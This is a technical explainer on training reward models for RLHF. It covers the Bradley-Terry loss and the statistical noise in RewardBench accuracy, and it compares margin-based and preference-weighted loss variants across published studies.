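# Ensembles and margin-based losses for reward models: which improvements have helped and which have not

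## How reward models are trained and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model is a language model that gives a response to a prompt a single score, meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the set of methods behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers have proposed many changes to the standard way of training them. Some change the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the scores of two responses must differ more when people's preference between them is stronger. Others train several reward models and combine their scores, which is called an ensemble. Lambert (2026) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that changes to the loss "have not solidified into a single best practice". Judging whether any of these changes helps requires knowing what the standard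 loss does and how large a difference in measured accuracy must be to be meaningful.

### From preference pairs to a loss

RLHF in its basic form has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs, in which annotators label the better of two responses to a prompt "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train a reward model to predict the choice. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model being trained (the policy), scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can also be used without further training, in best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In both uses the reward model stands in for human judgement, and pushing its score too high eventually makes responses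 worse by the true standard, which is known as over-optimisation.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a base model, either pretrained or already tuned to follow instructions, and adding a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number. They commonly train for a single pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting, but this may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with various base models and datasets, and eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

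The loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i, a positive number, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A linear layer can output any number, positive or negative, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r). With r⁺ for the score of the chosen response and r⁻ for that of the rejected one, dividing top and bottom by exp(r⁺) gives

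P(chosen preferred) = exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r⁺ − r⁻))) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product over pairs into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. What remains for each pair is the Bradley-Terry loss:

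loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 1.8 and the rejected one 0.6. The score gap, chosen minus rejected, is 1.2. The model therefore assigns a probability of σ(1.2), or about 0.77, to the annotator's choice, and the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the two scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), so the push towards a wider gap has size 0.23 in the first case, 0.77 in the second and only 0.05 at a gap of 3. Wrongly ordered pairs therefore influence the updates most, while correctly ordered pairs with a wide gap have a small but nonzero effect.

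The annotator's judgement determines only which response gets the plus sign in this formula. In some datasets annotators also record how strongly they prefer the chosen response, for instance whether it is slightly better, better or much better, but the standard loss does not use this information.

### The constant that the loss leaves open

The loss depends on differences between scores, and this has a consequence that matters a good deal for ensembles. Take any reward model r(x, y), with x the prompt and y the response, and add a quantity C(x) that may vary from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt. The new gap for a pair is

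[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

C(x) cancels, so the loss on every pair in the dataset is unchanged. The scores in the example above could equally be 11.8 and 10.6 or −8.2 and −9.4, and the preference data do not determine which.

A score of 2 from one reward model therefore need not mean the same as a score of 2 from another, even when both were trained on the same data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum or median of several models' scores meaningless. If one model scores two responses 1.8 and 0.6, and a second scores them 10.6 and 11.8, the minimum is the first model's score both times. The second model's opposite ranking is ignored only because its scores are higher overall. A plain average is safer for ranking responses to one prompt, because each model's constant offset shifts every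 response's average by the same amount. To fix the problem, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair towards being centred on zero.

To gauge the size of the constant in practice, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts and how much between responses to the same prompt. On the validation part of HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings, the between-prompt share was 0.45 to 0.64 for three released reward models trained on preference pairs, but about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. Part of the constant is useful, however. On an older dataset where human ratings do differ by prompt, subtracting an estimate of each prompt's mean score worsened the selection of the top 30 percent of responses across all prompts.

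### Preference accuracy and the two RewardBench tests

The usual measure of a reward model is its preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Only the order within a pair counts, so adding a prompt-dependent constant C(x) to both scores has no effect, and a correct pair with a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gap of 5. A new loss can therefore change the gaps considerably without changing accuracy.

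Early work measured accuracy on held-out parts of the training datasets, where disagreement among annotators limited the best attainable accuracy to around 60 to 70 percent. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The pairs fall into four categories. Chat contains ordinary conversation in which one response is fairly obviously better. Chat Hard has subtler pairs, many of them written to fool automatic judges with a polished answer to a slightly different question. Safety covers requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only look dangerous. Reasoning pairs correct mathematics with faulty solutions, and working code with buggy code in six programming languages.

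The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. The original overall score also included a fifth category, drawn from earlier test sets, at half weight, so older figures may not be comparable with newer ones. ArmoRM, the top open model in the original paper, scored 89.0 by the original formula, while its four main category scores average 90.8.

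By October 2024 the best entry on the public leaderboard had reached 94.1, which left little room to tell strong models apart. Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than the original in two ways. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, and in most domains the model must pick one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The six domains are factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). Focus tests whether a response stays on the question. The final score is again an unweighted average of the domain scores.

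Ties is the only part of either benchmark where the size of the gap between rewards affects the result. Its prompts have several equally good answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and the rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

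Models score roughly 20 points lower on the second benchmark than on the first. The leading model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on focus but only 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instruction following. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* still listed it as the best of the reward models that output only a score. Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, reached 81.1. The paper's own procedure lets that judge consult criteria and run checks before deciding, which raised its score to 85.0, or 86.0 with extra material for individual questions.

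### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a finite sample of pairs, and a different sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a category with n pairs and accuracy p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table applies this formula to a reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) that was trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For Reasoning, the calculation treats the mathematics and code halves separately and assumes equal accuracy on both.

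| RewardBench category | Pairs | Score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97.5 | 0.8 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 80.3 | 1.9 |
| Safety | 740 | 90.5 | 1.1 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 97.9 | 0.4 |
| Average of the four | 2,985 | 91.5 | 0.6 |

The last line is the square root of the sum of the four squared errors, divided by four. A 95 percent interval around 91.5 runs from about 90.4 to 92.7. Chat Hard contributes nearly two thirds of the variance but has less than a sixth of the pairs. The overall average would shift by one point if 18 Chat Hard pairs all switched from right to wrong, or all from wrong to right.

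The same calculation for the leading model on RewardBench 2 gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, if we treat its ties score as a simple proportion. The best models score further below the maximum on RewardBench 2 than on the first benchmark, but its small domains make the average noisier.

If two models each scored near 91.5 on RewardBench and their errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The standard error is smaller when the models are tested on the same items, because many pairs are easy or hard for both and don't affect the difference. Only pairs that exactly one model orders correctly affect it. If these make up a share d of the n pairs in the test, the standard error of the difference is close to √(d/n). On Chat Hard, independent errors would put d at 32 percent and the standard error at 2.6 points. If d were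 10 percent, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

In practice, reward models' errors overlap heavily. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on the same data with different targets and found that two of them, with accuracies of 66 and 68 percent, ordered 16 percent of response pairs differently. If their errors had been independent, they would have differed on about 44 percent. If a similar overlap held on RewardBench, the standard error of a difference in accuracy would drop from 0.8 to about 0.5 points. Tables of category scores don't show how often two models order pairs differently, so readers usually have to guess at this reduction.

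All of this applies to two particular trained models, but researchers usually want to compare training recipes, and the same recipe produces a different model each time. Changing only the seed, the random number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data, is enough to change the result. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, varying only the seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1.2 points. In *Poolwise*, two runs of the same configuration ordered 15 to 19 percent of pairs differently, as much as models with different targets did. Outside reward modelling, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between fine-tuning runs of one language model was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark.

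Comparisons between losses also depend on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Changing the loss changes the size of the updates, so a learning rate that suits one loss may work poorly for another. Wang and colleagues settled on 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for two variants of it. Separate searches are fairer than a shared setting, but each search picks the best of several noisy runs. If 24 settings were equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the best would on average score about a point higher than the typical one. If the same test items are used to choose the setting and to report its accuracy, the published score includes that extra point, and a loss that received a longer search gains an unfair advantage. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski avoided this for their two main losses by giving each 24 trials, choosing settings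 on held-out training pairs and then retraining with five seeds.

Comparisons between papers are also subject to error because the same model can score differently when it is evaluated again. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored seven released models on the two benchmarks, their figures typically differed from the published ones by 0.35 points, and by 1.0 at most. ArmoRM, which was not one of the seven, scored 4.8 points below its published result on RewardBench 2.

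On RewardBench, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. This estimate assumes that item sampling contributes 0.5 points to the error in the difference, and that each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, which is towards the low end of what Eisenstein and colleagues observed on other test sets. The standard error may be slightly lower because these two sources overlap. A gap of half a point is therefore well within chance, and a gap must be nearly two points to reach the conventional 95 percent threshold. Using five seeds per recipe reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points, but more seeds help little because the error from item sampling remains.

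## Adding a margin to the loss

The standard loss ignores preference strength. One remedy is to require a wider score gap where the preference is stronger. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, did this for one of the reward models behind Meta's chat assistants. They subtracted a required gap m, the margin, inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m).

The margin m depends on how the annotator rated the pair. It is large when the chosen response is clearly better and zero when the two are nearly equal, which leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

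### The gradient and what it teaches

The slope of the margin loss with respect to the score gap is −(1 − σ(gap − m)), which is the standard slope moved to the right by m. For a pair with a gap of 1 and no margin, the slope has size 1 − σ(1), or about 0.27, and the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3, the slope has size 1 − σ(−2), or about 0.88, and the loss is 2.13. The pair is already in the right order, but it now influences the update as much as a pair without a margin whose rejected response scores 2 points higher than the chosen one. As the gap grows, the size of the slope falls gradually, with no cut-off at the margin. It is 0.5 at a gap of 3, 0.27 at a gap of 4 and 0.05 at a gap of 6.

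Scores trained with a margin lose their Bradley-Terry meaning. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B. The standard loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the sigmoid turns that gap back into 80 percent. If every comparison carries a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 4.1, which the sigmoid would turn into 98 percent. Response A still scores higher, because a uniform margin never changes the sign of the best gap. A model that could fit each pair separately would therefore have the same preference accuracy with or without the margin. Real models share their parameters across all pairs, so a margin can change the ordering of some pairs by putting more weight on others, but the formula does not guarantee that the change is an improvement.

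A margin that varies with preference strength adds information. Suppose two annotators disagree about the same two responses: one rates A significantly better, with a margin of 3, and the other rates B slightly better, with a margin of 1. Under the standard loss, the two labels cancel out and the best reward gap is zero. Under the margin loss, the two gradients balance when 3 − gap = 1 + gap, so the best gap is 1 in favour of A, the response with the stronger preference. Whether this raises accuracy in practice depends on how often such conflicts occur among similar pairs and whether annotators' strength ratings are reliable enough to settle them.

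### Llama 2's ablation and Llama 3's decision

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Touvron and colleagues used these ratings to set two margin schedules, one with small margins and one with large margins. They trained the helpfulness reward model with each schedule and without any margin, and measured accuracy on Meta's held-out pairs.

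| Rating of the chosen response | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin (%) | Accuracy, small margin (%) | Accuracy, large margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

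Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points with the small margin and by 0.4 with the large one. The largest gain, 1.6 points, came on the pairs with the strongest ratings, where the margin was largest. On the closest pairs, the large margin lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. This pattern fits the intended mechanism, and Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. But such pairs are a minority in this test set, and the overall average is much closer to the accuracy on weakly rated pairs.

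A difference of half a point is hard to distinguish from chance. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each weekly batch of annotations, so the 14 batches provide at most about 14,000 helpfulness pairs. If two runs rank the responses differently in 15 percent of pairs, as repeated runs in *Poolwise* did, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points from sampling alone. A standard deviation of half a point between seeds would raise the standard error to about 0.8. The appendix reports a single accuracy for each schedule and omits the model size, the number of runs, and whether the team searched for a new learning rate when it changed the loss. The later HelpSteer2-Preference comparison is better controlled in this respect because it used separate learning-rate searches.

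The margin had a more visible effect on the scores themselves, which moved towards both extremes until histograms of the test-set scores had two peaks. The large margin made the split more pronounced. This follows from the gradient, which for pairs with high ratings keeps pushing the two scores apart long after the gradient of the standard loss would have become small. The stretching does not harm best-of-n sampling as long as the order of the scores stays the same. However, Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which they used to train the chat model, can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. They recommended work on calibrating the scores.

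Meta removed the margin from the loss for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the objective was otherwise the same as Llama 2's, and that the team saw diminishing improvements from the margin as the preference data grew. Meta published no ablation, so readers cannot tell how large the gain was at any amount of data, or whether it disappeared or only became too small to justify an extra term. The paper lists "managing complexity" as one of its three main concerns, so Meta might have dropped the margin even if it still gave a small gain.

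The decline may have occurred because the margin affected a smaller share of each new batch of Llama 2 data. Both schedules set the margin to zero for the closest pairs. As the chat model improved from batch to batch, its responses became harder to tell apart, so the share of pairs rated negligibly better or unsure rose sharply and the share rated significantly better fell. Meta did not test this explanation.

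### Larger margins for clearer pairs

Most public preference datasets record only which response won, so using a margin with them requires estimating preference strength some other way. The simplest substitute for human ratings is ratings from a strong language model. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 sort response pairs into four levels much like Meta's. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of assistant responses compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training with the resulting margins raised accuracy from 60.8 to 61.7 percent on the dataset's test set, and from 64.3 to 65.6 percent on the part that GPT-4 had rated.

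In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried margins written by GPT-4o, using Qwen2.5-7B as the base model and 80,000 public preference pairs from the company Skywork. Accuracy rose from 87.4 to 88.2 on RewardBench but fell from 66.8 to 66.2 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. All these changes are small, and no repeated runs were reported for any of them.

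Reward models can also be used to estimate preference strength. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data. For each training pair, they averaged the ten gaps between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, then used the mean as the margin when training a new reward model from the same base. The mean gap was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refused a request for a singer's home address and the rejected one complied. It was 0.003 for a pair of nearly identical follow-up questions about a running routine.

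These estimates do carry information about label quality. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation data, it agreed with the original label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest mean gap, 54.4 percent of pairs with a mean gap near zero, and only 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest. The mean gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

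For such pairs the margin is negative, which reduces their influence. With a margin of −5.86, the value for one of the paper's examples, a pair whose scores are equal receives a push of 0.003 instead of the usual 0.5. The rule thus does two jobs at once, emphasising clear pairs and nearly ignoring suspicious ones. (The paper's printed formula places the margin outside the sigmoid, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. The accompanying text describes the Llama 2 form, and that is presumably what the team ran.)

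The evidence that the margin improves accuracy is a set of curves, with no table of final values. On HH-RLHF as a whole, the curve with the margin lies above the baseline. When the team trained only on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought a minor improvement. It did little to counter wrong labels, even though it could be negative. On the original validation set, accuracy with the margin peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, as it did for the baseline. On the two validation sets that used GPT-4's labels, accuracy fluctuated considerably for both models. Reversing or softening the suspicious labels gave steadier results. All three validation sets came from HH-RLHF, so they do not show how the margin affects accuracy on other kinds of data. The baseline and the margin model used the same learning rate, and the paper reports no repeats of the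 comparison, although the team could have estimated the variation from its ten baseline runs.

Fang and colleagues avoid the cost of ten extra models by taking the margin from the reward model's own ability to generate text. If the reward model keeps its base model's output layer for predicting words, it can still assign a probability to any response. Their Act-Adaptive Margin is the difference in log-probability between the two responses:

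m = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x),

where π is the language model inside the reward model. A response that the model would be likely to write itself counts in this scheme as the better one. If the chosen response is the more probable, the margin is positive and the pair gets more weight; if the rejected one is, the margin is negative and the pair gets less. At equal scores, a margin of 3 gives a push of 0.95 and a margin of −3 a push of 0.05. As written, the formula sums over tokens. A long rejected response is improbable simply because it is long, and so it raises the margin for reasons unrelated to quality. To stop the model from losing its ability to generate text during training, Fang and colleagues add the ordinary language-modelling loss with a weight of 0.01.

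They designed the method for role-playing assistants that imitate fictional or real characters. Experts labelled 4,873 pairs for consistency with the character's background and 4,600 for how engaging the character was. The team trained one reward model on each set, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tests used 1,000 pairs with characters from the training data and 1,000 with new ones.

| Training method | Consistency, known characters (%) | Consistency, new characters (%) | Engagement, known characters (%) | Engagement, new characters (%) |
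|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Margin only | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Margin and language-modelling loss | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |

The margin by itself brought gains of 5 to 12 points, more than the sampling of test pairs can explain. The paper's headline improvement of 13 percent is larger because it also includes the effects of the language-modelling loss and a further stage of training on unlabelled data. The ablation covers only three of the four combinations of margin and language-modelling loss, and the label of the Bradley-Terry row doesn't make clear whether that baseline kept the extra loss. On new characters, the baseline is barely better than guessing. The paper reports only one learning rate for reward-model training and one result per condition, so some of the gain may be due to a poorly tuned baseline.

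The general-purpose comparison on the Skywork data is a more demanding test because the ordinary loss works well there. The Act-Adaptive Margin raised the RewardBench average from 87.4 to 90.5, compared with 88.2 for GPT-4o's margins. This gain of 3.1 points is larger than the nearly two points needed for a difference between two single runs to be convincing. More than half of it comes from the Reasoning category, which rose from 88.0 to 94.8. On JudgeBench, the average rose by 1.3 points, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 85.7 to 75.0 while coding rose from 59.5 to 66.7. Such large swings in opposite directions suggest a good deal of noise. The RewardBench result is still among the better pieces of evidence for a margin, and a repeat with several seeds and a tuned baseline would be useful.

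### Larger margins for harder pairs

All the methods so far give a larger margin to pairs in which the chosen response appears clearly better. Other researchers have done the reverse, giving the largest margins to pairs with small or negative score gaps so that training focuses on the pairs the model separates poorly.

Qin and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind that needs neither ratings nor extra models. At each training step, they average the score gap over the current batch. Pairs with a gap below the average get that average as their margin, and the rest keep the standard loss. If the average is 1.5, a pair with a gap of 1.4 receives a push of 0.52 and a pair with a gap of 1.6 receives only 0.17, so pairs with nearly equal gaps can count very differently. The average also rises as the gaps grow, and some pairs always lie below it.

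The rule treats doubtful labels in the opposite way to the averaged gaps of Wang, Zheng and colleagues. A mislabelled pair will often have a negative gap. At a gap of −1, the standard loss gives the pair a weight of 0.73, and a margin of 1.5 raises this to 0.92. Yet Qin and colleagues present the margin as a way to reduce the effect of noisy data. Both teams worked with HH-RLHF, where the combined scores of ten models contradicted the labels on a quarter of the training pairs.

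Qin and colleagues tested five base models on six preference datasets and reported that adding a margin improved accuracy in all 30 comparisons. The average gain across the datasets was 2.1 percentage points for Pythia-410M, the smallest model, and 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 points for the models with 1.1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, respectively. Llama-7B-chat, the largest and most accurate model, gained 0.4 points on average, with gains on individual datasets between 0.15 and 0.72. The largest single gain was on HH-RLHF, where Pythia-410M's accuracy rose from 58.9 to 65.2 percent.

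The margin improved accuracy in all thirty comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, even though many of the individual gains could be. One test set has only 952 pairs. If two models order a tenth of those pairs differently, the standard error of their difference is about one percentage point, and Llama-7B-chat gained 0.65 there. A consistent advantage can also come from the training set-up. The team trained every model, with both losses, for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶. Pythia-410M's baseline on HH-RLHF is nearly 9 points below Pythia-1.4B's, and adding the margin closes most of that gap. An undertrained baseline would produce the same pattern, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might then have helped as much as the margin did. The paper reports no repeated seeds. It names poor performance on unfamiliar data as a main motivation, but all its accuracy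 tests use held-out parts of established preference datasets, and none separately tests transfer from one dataset to another.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, base the margin on two signs of difficulty: how similar the two responses are and how small the score gap is. They calculate it for a whole batch of B pairs at a time. Their procedure compares every chosen response i with every rejected response j in the batch, including responses to different prompts, and assigns each combination a cost:

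C_ij = 0.5 × S_ij + 0.5 × (1 − σ(r_i⁺ − r_j⁻)).

Here S_ij is the cosine similarity of the model's internal states at the end of the two responses. The cost C_ij is high when the responses are similar and the chosen one has no clear lead. Optimal transport, a method for finding the lowest-cost way to turn one distribution into another, then produces a table of weights T_ij that matches chosen with rejected responses at low total cost. A small added term keeps the weights spread out. The margin for pair i is the sum over j of T_ij × C_ij.

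This rule is puzzling because most of the score differences that enter the cost are between responses to different prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the margin loss nor the standard loss, so these differences are partly arbitrary.

The size of the margin is also puzzling. In the published formulas, the weights for each chosen response add up to 1/B and no cost exceeds 1, so the margin cannot exceed 1/B. With the listed batch size of 128, it is below 0.008, which would raise the push on a pair with a gap of 1 from 0.269 to 0.270. The paper also tests a simpler variant that adds up the costs without transport weights. If the costs average 0.5, its margins would be around 64, more than ten thousand times as large, and nearly every pair would get a push of 1. Yet both variants learned faster than the baselines and ended with higher validation accuracy. The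 code may rescale the margins in a way that the formulas omit. If it does not, the margin can hardly have caused the improvement.

The main comparison used gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, trained on 40,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. The other three test sets in the table come from outside that collection.

| Method | Unified Feedback (%) | HHH Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) | RewardBench (%) |
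|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with language-modelling loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

APLOT beats the ordinary loss by 5 points in distribution and by 6 to 11 points out of distribution. However, Li and colleagues took all the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings or evaluation code could account for some of the gain. They also report no repeated seeds. The constant margin contains no estimate of difficulty or preference strength, yet it gained 0.8 to 1.9 points on three of the four tests. The language-modelling loss, which involves no margin, did better than the constant margin on every test. The Act-Adaptive Margin's strongest role-play results combine a margin with the same kind of loss, so that loss may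 explain part of them.

Little of the advantage remains with a larger base model and a stronger baseline. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork's preference data, and the resulting model scored 92.1 on RewardBench. Two published reward models of the same size and family scored 91.8 and 92.5. On RM-Bench, a harder test that includes subtle errors and differences in style, their model scored 71.7 and the better of the two published models scored 70.1. The paper's best RewardBench score, 94.4, came from applying APLOT to the published model that had scored 92.5. This involved additional training, and the paper does not include a run that gave the published model the same additional training with the ordinary loss.

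Li and colleagues also trained several methods on 20,000 Skywork pairs after corrupting a fifth of the labels. Average accuracy on Unified Feedback, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench was 72.4 percent for the ordinary loss, 74.0 for a constant margin and 76.2 for APLOT. Most of APLOT's gain over the ordinary loss came from HHH Alignment, where accuracy rose from 72.9 to 81.8 percent. The gain on Unified Feedback was 0.3 points, compared with 5 points in the gemma-2b-it comparison.

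## Weighting pairs by preference strength, and ordinal models

Preference strength can also enter the loss as a weight. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by the strength m instead of subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid:

loss = −m log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

Here m is 1 if the chosen response is slightly better, 2 if it is better and 3 if it is much better. This scaled loss has the same effect as putting m copies of each pair into the training data.

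### One pair under three losses

The table shows a pair in which annotators rated one response much better than the other, so m is 3 both as a margin and as a weight. The push is again the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score gap.

| Score gap | Plain loss | Plain push | Margin loss | Margin push | Scaled loss | Scaled push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.146 | 0.14 |
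| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.940 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 4.018 | 0.98 | 3.940 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.95 | 6.002 | 1.00 | 9.146 | 2.86 |

At a gap of 3, the scaled loss has a small gradient, while the margin loss's gradient is still half its maximum. At a gap of −3, the margin adds almost nothing because the margin loss's gradient can never exceed 1, whereas the weight triples the scaled loss's gradient. The two gradients are equal at a gap of about 0.85. The scaled loss therefore puts its extra gradient on strongly rated pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right, while the margin loss puts much of its extra gradient on widening gaps that are already in the right direction.

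Wang and colleagues argue that the margin's high loss at a gap of 1 could move the model away from predictions it already has right. But training follows the slope of the loss, not its value, and at that gap the two losses have nearly the same slope. They argue more persuasively that the weights reduce the influence of pairs with only a slight difference, where annotators make more mistakes. About 43 percent of the pairs with a clear winner in their data are rated "slightly better", but these carry only 20 to 27 percent of the total weight under the scaled loss.

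Weights also distort the scores less than margins do. If every label has the same weight, the best gap is the same as under the plain loss, whereas a uniform margin widens it. Unequal weights do shift the best gap. In the earlier case of two annotators who disagree, one rating A much better and the other rating B slightly better, the best gap with weights is log 3, or 1.10, in favour of A, which is close to the gap of 1 under the margin loss.

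The formula does not require the weights 1, 2 and 3. The reward model INF-ORM uses 1, 3 and 10. If the three levels were equally common, the strongest third of the pairs would carry 71 percent of the total weight, compared with 50 percent under the original weights. The drawback is that the model would learn mostly from fewer pairs. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the effective sample size would be 59 percent of the number of pairs, compared with 86 percent under the original weights.

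### How reliable the strength labels are

The HelpSteer2-Preference labels come from three to five annotators per pair. Each annotator chose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marked both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 percent of tasks where these three ratings differed by more than two points, and the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

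Agreement between raters was measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more heavily than one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after the first two filtering steps and 0.878 after the zeros were removed. Much of this rise is automatic, because keeping only the three most similar ratings raises agreement by itself. The raw figure, which is only moderate, is the better guide to how well one person's strength rating predicts another's.

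The filtering seems to help. The best training recipe's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the team did not remove widely spread ratings, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the ratings instead of the closest three. Each drop is small enough to be chance, though both are in the expected direction.

Under the annotation guidelines, annotators were to choose "slightly better" only if the responses did not differ in correctness or in following instructions, and "much better" if one answer was correct and the other was not. A loss that gives more weight to strongly rated pairs therefore gives more weight to correctness than to style. This may suit RewardBench, which tests for checkable faults.

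### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss, starting some runs from the instruction-tuned model itself and others from a regression model. They had first trained the regression model to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators gave to each response separately.

| Starting point | Loss | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
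|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Instruction-tuned model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | None (as it stands) | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
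| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

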